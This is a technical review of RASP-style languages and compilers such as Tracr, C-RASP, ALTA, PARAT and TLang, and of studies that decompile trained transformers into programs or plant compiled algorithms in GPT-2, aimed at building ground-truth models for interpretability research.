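On the input 1, 0, 1, the products are 1, 0 and 4. Their average is 5/3, and multiplying by the length gives 5, which is 101 in binary. The number and the length together determine the input, so a single map can compute any computable function of it. No MLP layer of fixed size can do this for inputs of every length. This trick doesn't work in Tracr, because Tracr can't average these numbers, and a table of all possible strings would need more than a million entries for 20 bits.

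Knowing whether RASP can express a task is therefore not very informative. For a library, it matters more whether the program's steps correspond to steps a transformer would take.

Exact attention is also a problem, because the softmax formula never gives a position a weight of exactly 0. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in some transformers, changing one of *n* input tokens changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*. This limit applies when the transformer uses the same weights at every length, its position vectors stay within fixed bounds, and its other steps can magnify differences only by a limited factor. In RASP, a position can read a single other position exactly, so changing that one token can change the result completely at any length.

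For this reason, a known soft-attention transformer for *parity* (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd) gives "odd" and "even" outputs that get closer together as the input grows. A later step that needs a clear 0 or 1 can't use them.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that soft attention can simulate hard attention if the scores become sharper with length or the position vectors are allowed to grow. For example, if a head retrieves position numbers using PARAT's squared-distance score multiplied by a factor γ, its error is at most 1.5*e*^(−γ), however long the input. With γ = 10, that is less than 0.0001.

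The leak is negligible in Tracr's models. A selected position has *e*¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one, so it would take about 10⁴³ unselected positions to match it, and every Tracr model has a maximum input length. The objection matters for theorems about inputs of all lengths, but much less for a library of models that take short inputs.

### C-RASP and the depth theorem

C-RASP, the language of the search tool described earlier, is much more restricted than RASP so that its programs can be compiled exactly. Attention can only count how many positions so far satisfy a condition. The other steps can only combine true/false values, compare counts, add or subtract them, take the smaller or larger of two, or choose between them.

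Yang and Chiang compile these programs into transformers with ordinary soft attention and no maximum input length. A head that attends evenly to the special first token and the *i* tokens so far turns a count *C* into *C*/(*i* + 1). Tracr uses an MLP layer to recover the count, but Yang and Chiang mostly keep the fraction. Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing the fractions gives the same answer as comparing the counts. After "(()", for example, the counts of opening and closing brackets are 2 and 1, and the fractions are 2/4 and 1/4. On long inputs, a difference of one between counts becomes a tiny difference between fractions, and layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out, helps to scale it back up.

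Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, then proved an exact match. The *depth* of a C-RASP program is the number of counts nested inside one another. For every *k*, programs of depth *k* recognise exactly the same languages as fixed-precision transformers with *k* layers. The theorem has several conditions:

- The transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention, where it rounds only the final result.
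- Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.
- The transformer has no position encodings.
- Every input begins with the special first token.

The exception to rounding matters because, if the transformer also rounded inside attention, all the attention weights would become zero beyond some input length and no head could read anything. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) omits this exception from its summary of the theorem. For several kinds of position encoding, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove only that each transformer using them has an equivalent program in an extended version of the language, not the converse.

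A program of depth 1 can't tell the strings aabb and abab apart, because they contain the same number of each letter and end in the same letter. A program of depth 2 can count the a's that come after a b, and finds none in aabb and one in abab. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that each additional layer makes it possible to express some new language.

They also trained transformers on strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's. For strings with six blocks, accuracy was 37% with three layers and 100% with four, as their theory predicted. For twelve blocks, ten layers should have been enough, but accuracy reached only 62%. The theorem establishes what a network can represent, but not that training will find it.

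The bracket program from the previous section has depth 2, because it counts the positions where one count exceeds another, so two layers are enough. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues allow seven, one for each operation. They show that the compiled network needs about two dimensions for each variable, or about 18 plus a constant for this program. Their main result is a bound on the number of examples needed to learn a C-RASP program. The bound grows with the number of layers times the width. It assumes a learner that draws random weights until they fit all the examples, so it is at best a rough guide to gradient descent.

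C-RASP covers only part of what transformers can do in theory. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), it is strictly weaker than TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. But it closely matches the tasks on which trained transformers keep working on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The related language B-RASP, which manipulates sequences of bits, is too expressive to match these tasks as well. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) notes that B-RASP can express the "flip-flop" language, which requires recalling the most recently stored bit, although transformers do not learn this language efficiently.

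### Testing the limits on known mechanisms

The theorems concern whole tasks, but interpretability researchers usually want to know whether a program can describe a particular mechanism:

| Mechanism | Can a RASP program describe it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| induction | yes, if the current token has only one earlier match; otherwise simplified | RASP: even attention, one answer |
| suppressing a name | simplified | RASP: no token probabilities |
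| modular addition by rotations | yes | Tracr: no direct multiplication |
| recall of stored facts | simplified | Tracr: size of the tables |
| superposition | no | RASP: no directions; Tracr: separate dimensions |
| backup components | simplified | authors' choice |

**Induction.** Induction, which a small Transformer Program learned for the letter-and-number task, takes two lines of RASP with causal attention:

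```
before = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
guess  = aggregate(select(before, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

On the sequence a, b, c, a, the last position finds the b, because the token before it is a, and returns b. On a, b, a, c, a, it finds both b and c. A language model can make both more likely, but a Tracr model produces an equal mix of b and c, and its output step then has to pick one.

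Even the simple two-head explanation of induction heads is an idealisation. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* cites an experiment in which it explained only 35% of the improvement that induction heads brought. To explain more, researchers had to let the first head attend to the last three tokens and include two more heads in the explanation.

**Suppressing a name.** In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to avoid repeating "John". Some of its heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. A RASP program can do this, again with causal attention:

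```
copies   = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
marked   = tokens if a name and copies == 2, else "-"
repeated = aggregate(select(marked, tokens, key is a name), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(tokens, repeated,
                     key is a name other than the query), tokens)
```

At the second "John", `copies` is 2, so `repeated` is "John" at the end of the sentence. The last line then reads only "Mary". This reproduces the steering, but the program returns only "Mary", while GPT-2 still gives "John" some probability. Wang and colleagues also found heads that directly lower the score of the right name, which RASP can imitate only with separate score variables. InterpBench's circuit for this task is not a RASP program, so its last step can raise the scores of names directly.

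Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Small transformers trained on this task can represent each number as an angle. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which add up to 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, or 2. Lindner and colleagues mention that Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of such a network with their own idealised version and found that performance could improve, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

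RASP can express this algorithm, because a map can compute sines and cosines. The standard formula for adding angles is

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Tracr can't multiply two numerical variables directly, but it can approximate squares, so a programmer could in principle use *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4 to implement modular addition with rotations. It is much easier to write `(a + b) % 12`, which Tracr turns into a table with 144 entries. This program uses no rotations, so a library that lists "modular addition" may not contain the mechanism that researchers want to study.

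**Recall of stored facts.** A map from "France" to "Paris" is a valid RASP program, and Tracr compiles it into an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table. For "Burkina Faso", a head first has to copy "Burkina" to the position of "Faso" so that the next layer can look up the pair. Tracr's table would need an entry for every possible pair, which is 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and nearly all of those pairs are meaningless. A small vocabulary keeps the table small. But if a trained model spreads a fact over many neurons or layers, the table gives the same answers by a different mechanism.

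A RASP program can't specify superposition, in which a network stores variables in overlapping directions, because RASP names variables but not the directions that store them. Researchers can add overlap after compilation, as Lindner and colleagues did by compressing Tracr models, but the program's labels may then no longer describe the network accurately.

**Backup components.** Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally copy the name. A program can include a simple version of this. In the code below, `previous` selects the previous position, and `is_x` is a number that is 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise:

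```
main   = aggregate(previous, is_x)
spare  = aggregate(previous, is_x)
backup = 1 if spare - main > 0.5, else 0
output = main + backup
```

| | `main` | `spare` | `backup` | `output` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous token is "x" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| same input, `main` set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| previous token is not "x" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In normal use, `backup` is always 0, so a programmer who only wanted correct outputs would delete it. This helps explain why libraries built from tasks lack backups. People who build ground-truth models may also want to avoid backups, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did when they trained their networks. The program is still a simplification, because an MLP layer switches on the backup, whereas in GPT-2 the backup heads themselves change what they contribute.

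### Four replacement languages

Several groups have written languages that remove some of these limits:

| Language | Main additions | Compiles into | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTA | loops, sparse MLP rules, sets | transformer whose layers share weights | graded attention, arithmetic, probabilities |
| PARAT | vectors, multiplication, reading the best match | transformer with gated MLP layers | reading the internal variables |
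| PSL | repeated condition–action rules | special transformer with discrete attention only | realism |
| TLang | graded attention, token scores, chosen directions | transformer with rotary positions | describing large, noisy circuits |

#### ALTA

*ALTA* adds loops by giving every layer the same weights, so that each layer is one pass through the loop. Its parity program moves the answer one position to the right at each layer. A position waits until its left neighbour has finished, then combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit:

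| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 1, finished | 0 | 1 |
| after layer 1 | 1 | 1, finished | 1 |
| after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, finished |

The final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. RASP doesn't need a loop for this task, because a program can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. To compile that program, Tracr needs a table that covers every count up to the maximum length. ALTA's update rule is the same at every length, but an input of *n* tokens takes *n* − 1 layers. ALTA's advantage is clearer for step-by-step procedures, such as the parser its developers wrote for SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether models can combine familiar commands in new ways.

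ALTA's other main change is to MLP layers. Tracr gives each combination of values its own entry, while an ALTA programmer can list just the rules that matter. To recognise 5,000 five-letter words, a full table would need 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, while one rule per word would need only 5,000. The same approach would make the table of two-word country names practical.

A query in ALTA can also be a set of values, so a head can select every position whose key belongs to the set. An earlier MLP layer can compute any set, which allows arbitrary yes/no attention patterns. ALTA's interpreter is also stricter than Tracr's. If a head reads several categorical values at once, the result is undefined, and any later step that uses it raises an error. This check would catch the faulty running total that Tracr compiled without an error. But ALTA keeps RASP's yes/no attention, has limited support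 for numbers and can't model output probabilities, so although it can express more algorithms, they aren't much closer to the circuits in language models.

#### PARAT

Pan and colleagues built PARAT after Tracr proved impractical for their SAT solver. PARAT adds vectors and multiplication to RASP, and it also changes how a head chooses positions. A RASP selector tests each pair of positions separately, while a PARAT head averages the values at the positions with the highest score.

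A head that attends to the highest-scoring token can easily find the most recent token of some kind. For example, if it gives each separator between clauses its position number as a score and gives every other token 0, it attends to the latest separator. A RASP program needs two steps, first numbering the separators with a count and then reading the one whose number equals the count so far. Choosing the latest match would also settle the ambiguous case of induction, although a language model might still give weight to both candidates.

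Compiled PARAT models use soft attention, so they only approximate this choice. PARAT multiplies the scores by a setting called exactness, and the error falls exponentially as exactness rises. The SAT solver uses 20 by default, so a position that scores 1 below the winner gets about two billionths of the winner's weight. For a fixed set of weights, these errors still limit how large a formula the solver can handle. To help locate mistakes, PARAT can run a program in its exact form, as a set of basic operations, or as the finished network. Tracr users have to compare the program with the network without that middle stage.

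#### PSL

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain how a network could learn a pattern from one example in its prompt. In one task, the prompt shows "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)". The network then has to turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Other examples use random symbols, so knowledge of English can't help.

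The language PSL consists of *productions*. Each one checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes new values into other variables. The system runs through the productions repeatedly until it meets a stopping condition. A compiler translates the productions first into instructions for an abstract machine with queries, keys and values, and then into network weights. PSL can express any computation a Turing machine can carry out.

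The main attraction for a library is that these networks fill in a template from the prompt, which is much closer to what people ask of language models than squaring each number in a list. The designers also know what every connection in the network does. However, Smolensky and colleagues use only discrete attention, so a method that works on their networks would still need testing on ordinary transformers.

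#### TLang

Rousell takes the opposite approach with TLang, a language close to the weights. A program defines *features*, which are directions in the residual stream, and specifies each attention head and MLP neuron by what it reads and writes. For example, a neuron that detects two names in a row adds the features "previous token is a name" and "current token is a name", subtracts a threshold of 1, and outputs the result if it is positive. The output is 1 if both features are 1, and 0 if only one is.

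TLang supports rotary position embeddings, which many modern language models use. These embeddings rotate parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on position, so the match between them can depend on how far apart the tokens are. A programmer can choose the angles so that a head attends most to the previous token. In TLang, attention scores can take any value, and features can directly raise or lower the scores of output tokens.

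In Rousell's version of the name task, for example, the first head has to detect repeated tokens. Every token matches itself, so the head also attends to the special first token, which contributes −3, while each matching token contributes +3. The average is (3 − 3)/2 = 0 if there is no earlier copy. One earlier copy raises it to (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1, which marks the token as a repeat.

In the sentence about Mary and John, "to" also occurs twice, so the second head splits its suppression signal equally between "John" and "to". Before the usual scaling, every name has an attention score of 100 in the last head, and the half signal lowers the score of "John" to 50. Nearly all the attention then goes to "Mary". The RASP program made the same decision with a yes/no rule, but here a researcher can see how much each step affects the choice between the names.

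TLang normally gives features separate directions, but users can choose overlapping ones (superposition). This makes it the only one of the four languages that addresses most of the obstacles in the table of mechanisms. But a program that lists every head and neuron can become almost as hard to follow as the weights. Rousell added shortcuts for common patterns, such as categories and values arranged along a curve, and tested the compiler on idealised versions of induction and the name task. Rousell acknowledges that the language still needs ways to describe compressed features, the noise that training leaves behind, and computations that many components share.

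### Setting the weights by hand

A programming language isn't needed to build a known algorithm into a transformer. In AdderBoard, a 2026 contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The contest grew out of an experiment in which he gave two coding agents the same task. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644.

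The contest has separate rankings for networks with hand-coded weights and networks trained by a general learning method. The three smallest listed entries in each category all scored 100%:

| | Smallest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, parameters | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Trained, parameters | 62 | 67 | 83 |

These counts are lower than the number of weights in the network because a parameter that appears in several places counts only once, and fixed position encodings don't count. The network has to write the answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code may not do any of the addition.

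One hand-coded entry with 36 parameters uses graded attention weights, which yes/no selectors can't express. It uses ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, with the slope set to log 10, so each step back divides the weight by ten. If a head reads the digits 4, 7 and 2, starting with the nearest, their weighted sum is 4 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 4.72, apart from a constant factor. The attention weights thus supply the decimal place values. A RASP program could produce the same number by scaling the digits before averaging them, but the scaling would happen in an MLP layer.

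Only the hand-coded entries could serve as ground-truth models, because their authors chose the algorithm. These entries would also need clear descriptions of their steps, since the leaderboard has only short notes on the tricks they use. The leaderboard tests 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten edge cases, out of 10²⁰ possible pairs, so a perfect score is strong evidence of accuracy but does not prove that the network always adds correctly.

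## Do ordinarily trained transformers contain RASP-like programs?

Libraries are more useful as stand-ins for real networks if ordinary training, without a compiler or special constraints, also produces something like a RASP program. The best evidence that it sometimes does comes from Huang and colleagues, who rewrite small trained transformers as programs and then shorten the programs. It is much less clear whether this also happens in language models.

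### Rewriting a network as a program

Huang and colleagues write the programs in D-RASP, a language that keeps RASP's main operations but makes them graded. A selector holds a score, instead of true or false, for each pair of positions, and aggregate turns the scores into attention weights with softmax. A new operation, project, turns a variable into a score for each possible output token.

A program starts with two variables, the token and the position, each with one dimension for every possible value. The network mixes them in its residual stream, which at position *i* starts as *Et*ᵢ + *Pp*ᵢ. Here *t*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the two variables, and *E* and *P* are the embedding matrices. If *M* combines a head's query and key weights, the head's score for a pair of positions splits into four parts:

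$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M (Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^\top E^\top M E\, t_j + t_i^\top E^\top M P\, p_j + p_i^\top P^\top M E\, t_j + p_i^\top P^\top M P\, p_j$$

Each part becomes one select line. The matrix in the first part, *E*ᵀ*ME*, has a row for every query token and a column for every key token, so a researcher can look up how strongly the token 7 attends to the token 9. The head's averages of tokens and positions become new variables, and the MLP becomes an elementwise operation. The next layer's scores split in the same way.

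Layer normalisation makes it harder to turn a transformer into a program, because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. Huang and colleagues replace this number with a constant. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A variable can stay as it is or pass through any of the four heads, and the MLP adds a processed version of each of the five results. The program for a one-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string has 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer network that does the same task has 16,201,616.

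### Pruning and naming the parts

To find the lines that matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on every connection in the network and train the gates to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections kept})$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, so the connection carries no information about the input. Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then splits only the remaining ones into finer parts, which avoids writing out millions of lines. Both networks for the most-frequent-letter task were reduced to the same three steps: average all the tokens, use each letter's share as its score, and turn the scores into probabilities.

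A script then tries to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a simple named operation, such as "key equals query", "key is one position before the query" or "keep only the largest entry". In the published programs, it succeeded for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs. People have to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs.

A network counts as decompiled if a pruned program gives the same complete answer on at least 90% of inputs. The average match among decompiled networks was 95%, both before and after the naming step. But naming reduced the match for some networks, including one that counts upwards from one number to another, where it fell from 94% to 86%, below the threshold.

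### How many networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, copying, counting and addition, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the model had to list every symbol that could come next. The models had one, two or four layers, one to four heads per layer, and 16 to 256 dimensions. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150.

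For each task, the main results use the network that did best on longer inputs, out of 108 combinations of settings:

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 11 | 17 |
| Best network still works on longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, yielded a short program | 8 | 9 |
| Best network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, yielded a short program | 0 | 0 |

Of the 28 networks, 22 worked on longer inputs, and 17 of those (61% of all 28) yielded short programs. Three of the 17 programs use no attention. For strings of a's followed by b's, c's, d's and e's, the current letter alone determines what can come next. For strings that contain only 1s, the program is a constant.

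Picking the best of 108 settings probably makes the success rate higher than it would be for a typical network. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, using one group of settings per task. Of these 80 networks, 56 yielded programs, including all ten trained on sorting but only one of the ten trained on counting.

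These repeats also show that the networks that yield readable programs are not always the ones that handle longer inputs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten networks reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two still yielded programs. On a copying task, all ten reached 90%, but only seven yielded programs.

### A bracket program, line by line

One of the shortest programs that use attention handles balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It comes from a one-layer network with two heads and 256 dimensions:

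```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so each position averages evenly over all the tokens so far. The result contains the fractions of those tokens that are start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets.

The second line turns the fractions into three scores. The score for "(" is positive if the fraction of opening brackets exceeds the fraction of closing brackets by less than four times the fraction of start tokens. The score for ")" is positive if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the score for ending the string is positive if the two fractions are equal. The start token occurs exactly once, so its fraction is the amount that one token contributes at the current length, which lets the program test for a depth of four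 in strings of any length.

The third line passes the scores on unchanged, and the last converts each one into a separate yes or no:

| String so far | Start | Opening | Closing | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | "(" or the end |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | ")" |
| `(((()` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | "(" or ")" |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | "(" or the end |

The code matches the network on 99% of inputs, but the rule for the second line is a human interpretation. No named operation fitted this MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from sample inputs and outputs.

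The program also doesn't check whether a string is valid. In `())(`, a bracket closes too early, but the shares are equal, so the program would allow the string to end. This didn't matter in training or testing, because every string was valid. Labelling this network "bracket checker" in a library would overstate what it does.

Similar tasks gave less tidy results. The network for a maximum depth of 2 gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and its program has nine lines. The program for the depth 12 network has 14 lines, and the depth 3 network yielded no program.

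### Different algorithms from those in the libraries

Some of the recovered programs closely resemble ones that people would write. For example, the network that copies strings without repeated tokens uses the two steps of an induction head. But the sorting network, unlike the four-line RASP program, does not count how many numbers are smaller than each one.

The trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it first writes 4. Its single head then attends from the 4 to larger numbers, with the most weight on the closest, 9. The MLP keeps only the entry with the most weight, and the network writes 9. A yes/no selector can't express this weighting, because it would treat 9, 10 and 15 alike, as numbers larger than 4. This difference between the network and a RASP program comes partly from the task, since the network takes its own earlier output as input, whereas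 a RASP program returns the whole list at once. However, most language models also write one token at a time.

Like the bracket program, several recovered programs average tokens over the whole input. TracrBench's rule against averaging therefore excludes a mechanism that transformers readily learn in ordinary training.

A network can change its algorithm while its accuracy stays the same. One network learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. At training step 3,300, a head found the right place by adding two match scores. In the final version, an MLP first combined three tokens into one variable, and the head compared these combinations. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on the longest inputs, but a correct label for one version's algorithm would be wrong for the other.

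### Networks without a short program

The three algorithmic tasks that yielded no program were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The addition network got only half of the sums right even at the training lengths, so there was no correct method to recover. The parity network scored 94% at the training lengths and 63% on the longest inputs, where guessing would give about 50%.

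Pruning mostly left these networks densely connected. Huang and colleagues tested whether removing layer normalisation had caused this by putting it back, but most of the networks still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match.

Some networks yielded no program even on tasks that have neat ones. One network trained to count from one number to another was perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but got everything wrong beyond 100, and it yielded no program. Another network trained on the same task was 99% accurate on the longest inputs and yielded a program. Tests at the training lengths would not have distinguished the two networks.

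One possible explanation is that such networks follow a simple program on short inputs and behave erratically only on long ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 but did badly beyond length 100, and required the decompiled program to match the network only on the short inputs. They could then decompile three of the networks but not the other three, which seem to use complicated methods even on inputs they get right.

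Huang and colleagues attribute these results to the transformers rather than to a weakness in the method, because they expected networks that fail on longer inputs to rely on tangled heuristics. But a failed search can't prove that no short program exists. The method also failed on five formal-language networks that worked on long inputs, because replacing layer normalisation with a linear step changed their behaviour. One of these is the depth-3 bracket network, although the networks for depths 2 and 4 run similar programs.

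Building a library from tasks with neat programs also selects for unusually readable networks. For example, a compiled counting program would be a correct ground-truth model for parity but, as far as anyone can tell, a poor guide to what a transformer trained on parity does. A method that works on every model in such a library could still fail on the three networks that got the right answers through tangled computations.

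### Planting RASP algorithms in a language model

Huang and colleagues think that a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, but that it may contain short subprograms. The main reason to expect such subprograms is that real language models contain induction heads. Nobody has yet tested this with D-RASP. The method applies to models with GPT-2's type of position encoding, which most newer models don't use. Size is also a problem. By the same count that gave 16 million lines, a program for GPT-2 small would start at about 6 × 10³² lines.

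Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, start from the view that language models seldom learn RASP-like algorithms from natural text, so researchers have to insert them. They chose three tasks: checking whether each kind of bracket balances separately, counting the x's in a string, and adding two numbers. GPT-2-large scored at most 0.1% on each task before any extra training.

These scores are weak evidence that the algorithms were missing. The bracket task is a yes/no question with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the model didn't reply in the expected form. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, so we can't infer much from its failures about what current models learn from text.

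To plant an algorithm, Vergara-Browne and Soto compile it with Tracr and then fine-tune GPT-2-large with a loss that has three parts:

- errors on the task
- the mismatch between the compiled model's residual stream and a linear projection of GPT-2's, layer by layer
- changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text

After the last matched layer, they replace everything outside the projected directions with signals from another example, so the answer has to pass through the directions that hold the program's variables.

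The fine-tuned models scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, and their general language ability hardly changed. On the bracket task, adding noise to the planted directions reduced accuracy more than adding it to random ones, which suggests the model uses the planted variables.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test of whether the model runs the whole program. The comparison model had ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, without the compiled program:

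| Test | Would the compiled program solve it? | Planted algorithm (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that carry through every digit, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Counting in strings of only x's | yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting x's with every y changed to z | yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Brackets with the last one missing | yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| A new kind of bracket | no | 99.1 | 84.3 |
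| Bracket strings up to three times as long | no | 98.5 | 88.6 |

The clearest failure is in the third row, where changing y to z cut accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%, even though the counting program ignores every letter except x. The bracket model did much better, but its success on the last two tests can't come from the compiled program alone, because that program handles neither case.

The method therefore produces language models that contain a program's variables on familiar inputs but don't reliably run the program. The labels are also incomplete for testing circuit finders, because training matches the contents of the residual stream after each layer but doesn't control which heads and MLPs produce them.

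### Imitating attention heads with Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied every attention head in four ordinarily trained language models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of its strongest attention weights on simple children's stories. Claude then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention pattern, and revised it once after seeing the function's best and worst results. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150.

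They scored each program by how much its predicted pattern Â overlaps with the real pattern *A*:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head always puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the previous token, while a program puts all of its attention on the first. The score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

Hayes and colleagues report average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, and a clearly lower score for BERT. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 0.61 and 0.67, and the abstract gives a median of up to 0.70. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

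All these figures use the best program in the collection for each head. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, that program was written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama. Claude's explanations of particular heads were therefore fairly poor, but the collection included general patterns that fitted many heads.

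The next test replaced real attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Models largely kept their accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks with 30% to 40% of heads replaced.

In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, switching heads off raised perplexity more than replacing the same heads with programs at every level tested, so the programs do preserve something useful. In TinyLlama, the two methods did equally well on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were switched off or replaced. On the benchmarks, switching heads off worked about as well as using the programs up to roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. The benchmark results therefore don't support the claim by Hayes and colleagues that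 the programs almost completely capture what 30% to 40% of heads do.

The programs also describe less of the network than D-RASP does. They predict where a head attends, but the original weights still determine what it copies and how later layers use it. Even a perfect match would not show that the head follows a RASP-like rule, because a program can use a ready-made grammar parser, while the network must compute any grammar it needs in earlier layers.

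Many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues note that some of the heads these programs approximate occasionally do something else. The score can hide this behaviour. Suppose a head attends to the first token at nine positions out of ten and does something useful only at the tenth. A program that always picks the first token would score 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, which is above the average for every model in the study, even though the program misses the useful behaviour. Attention to the first token may mean only that a yes/no rule found no match, as in Tracr's models. Testing this would require scoring the programs separately at the positions where the head attends to other tokens.
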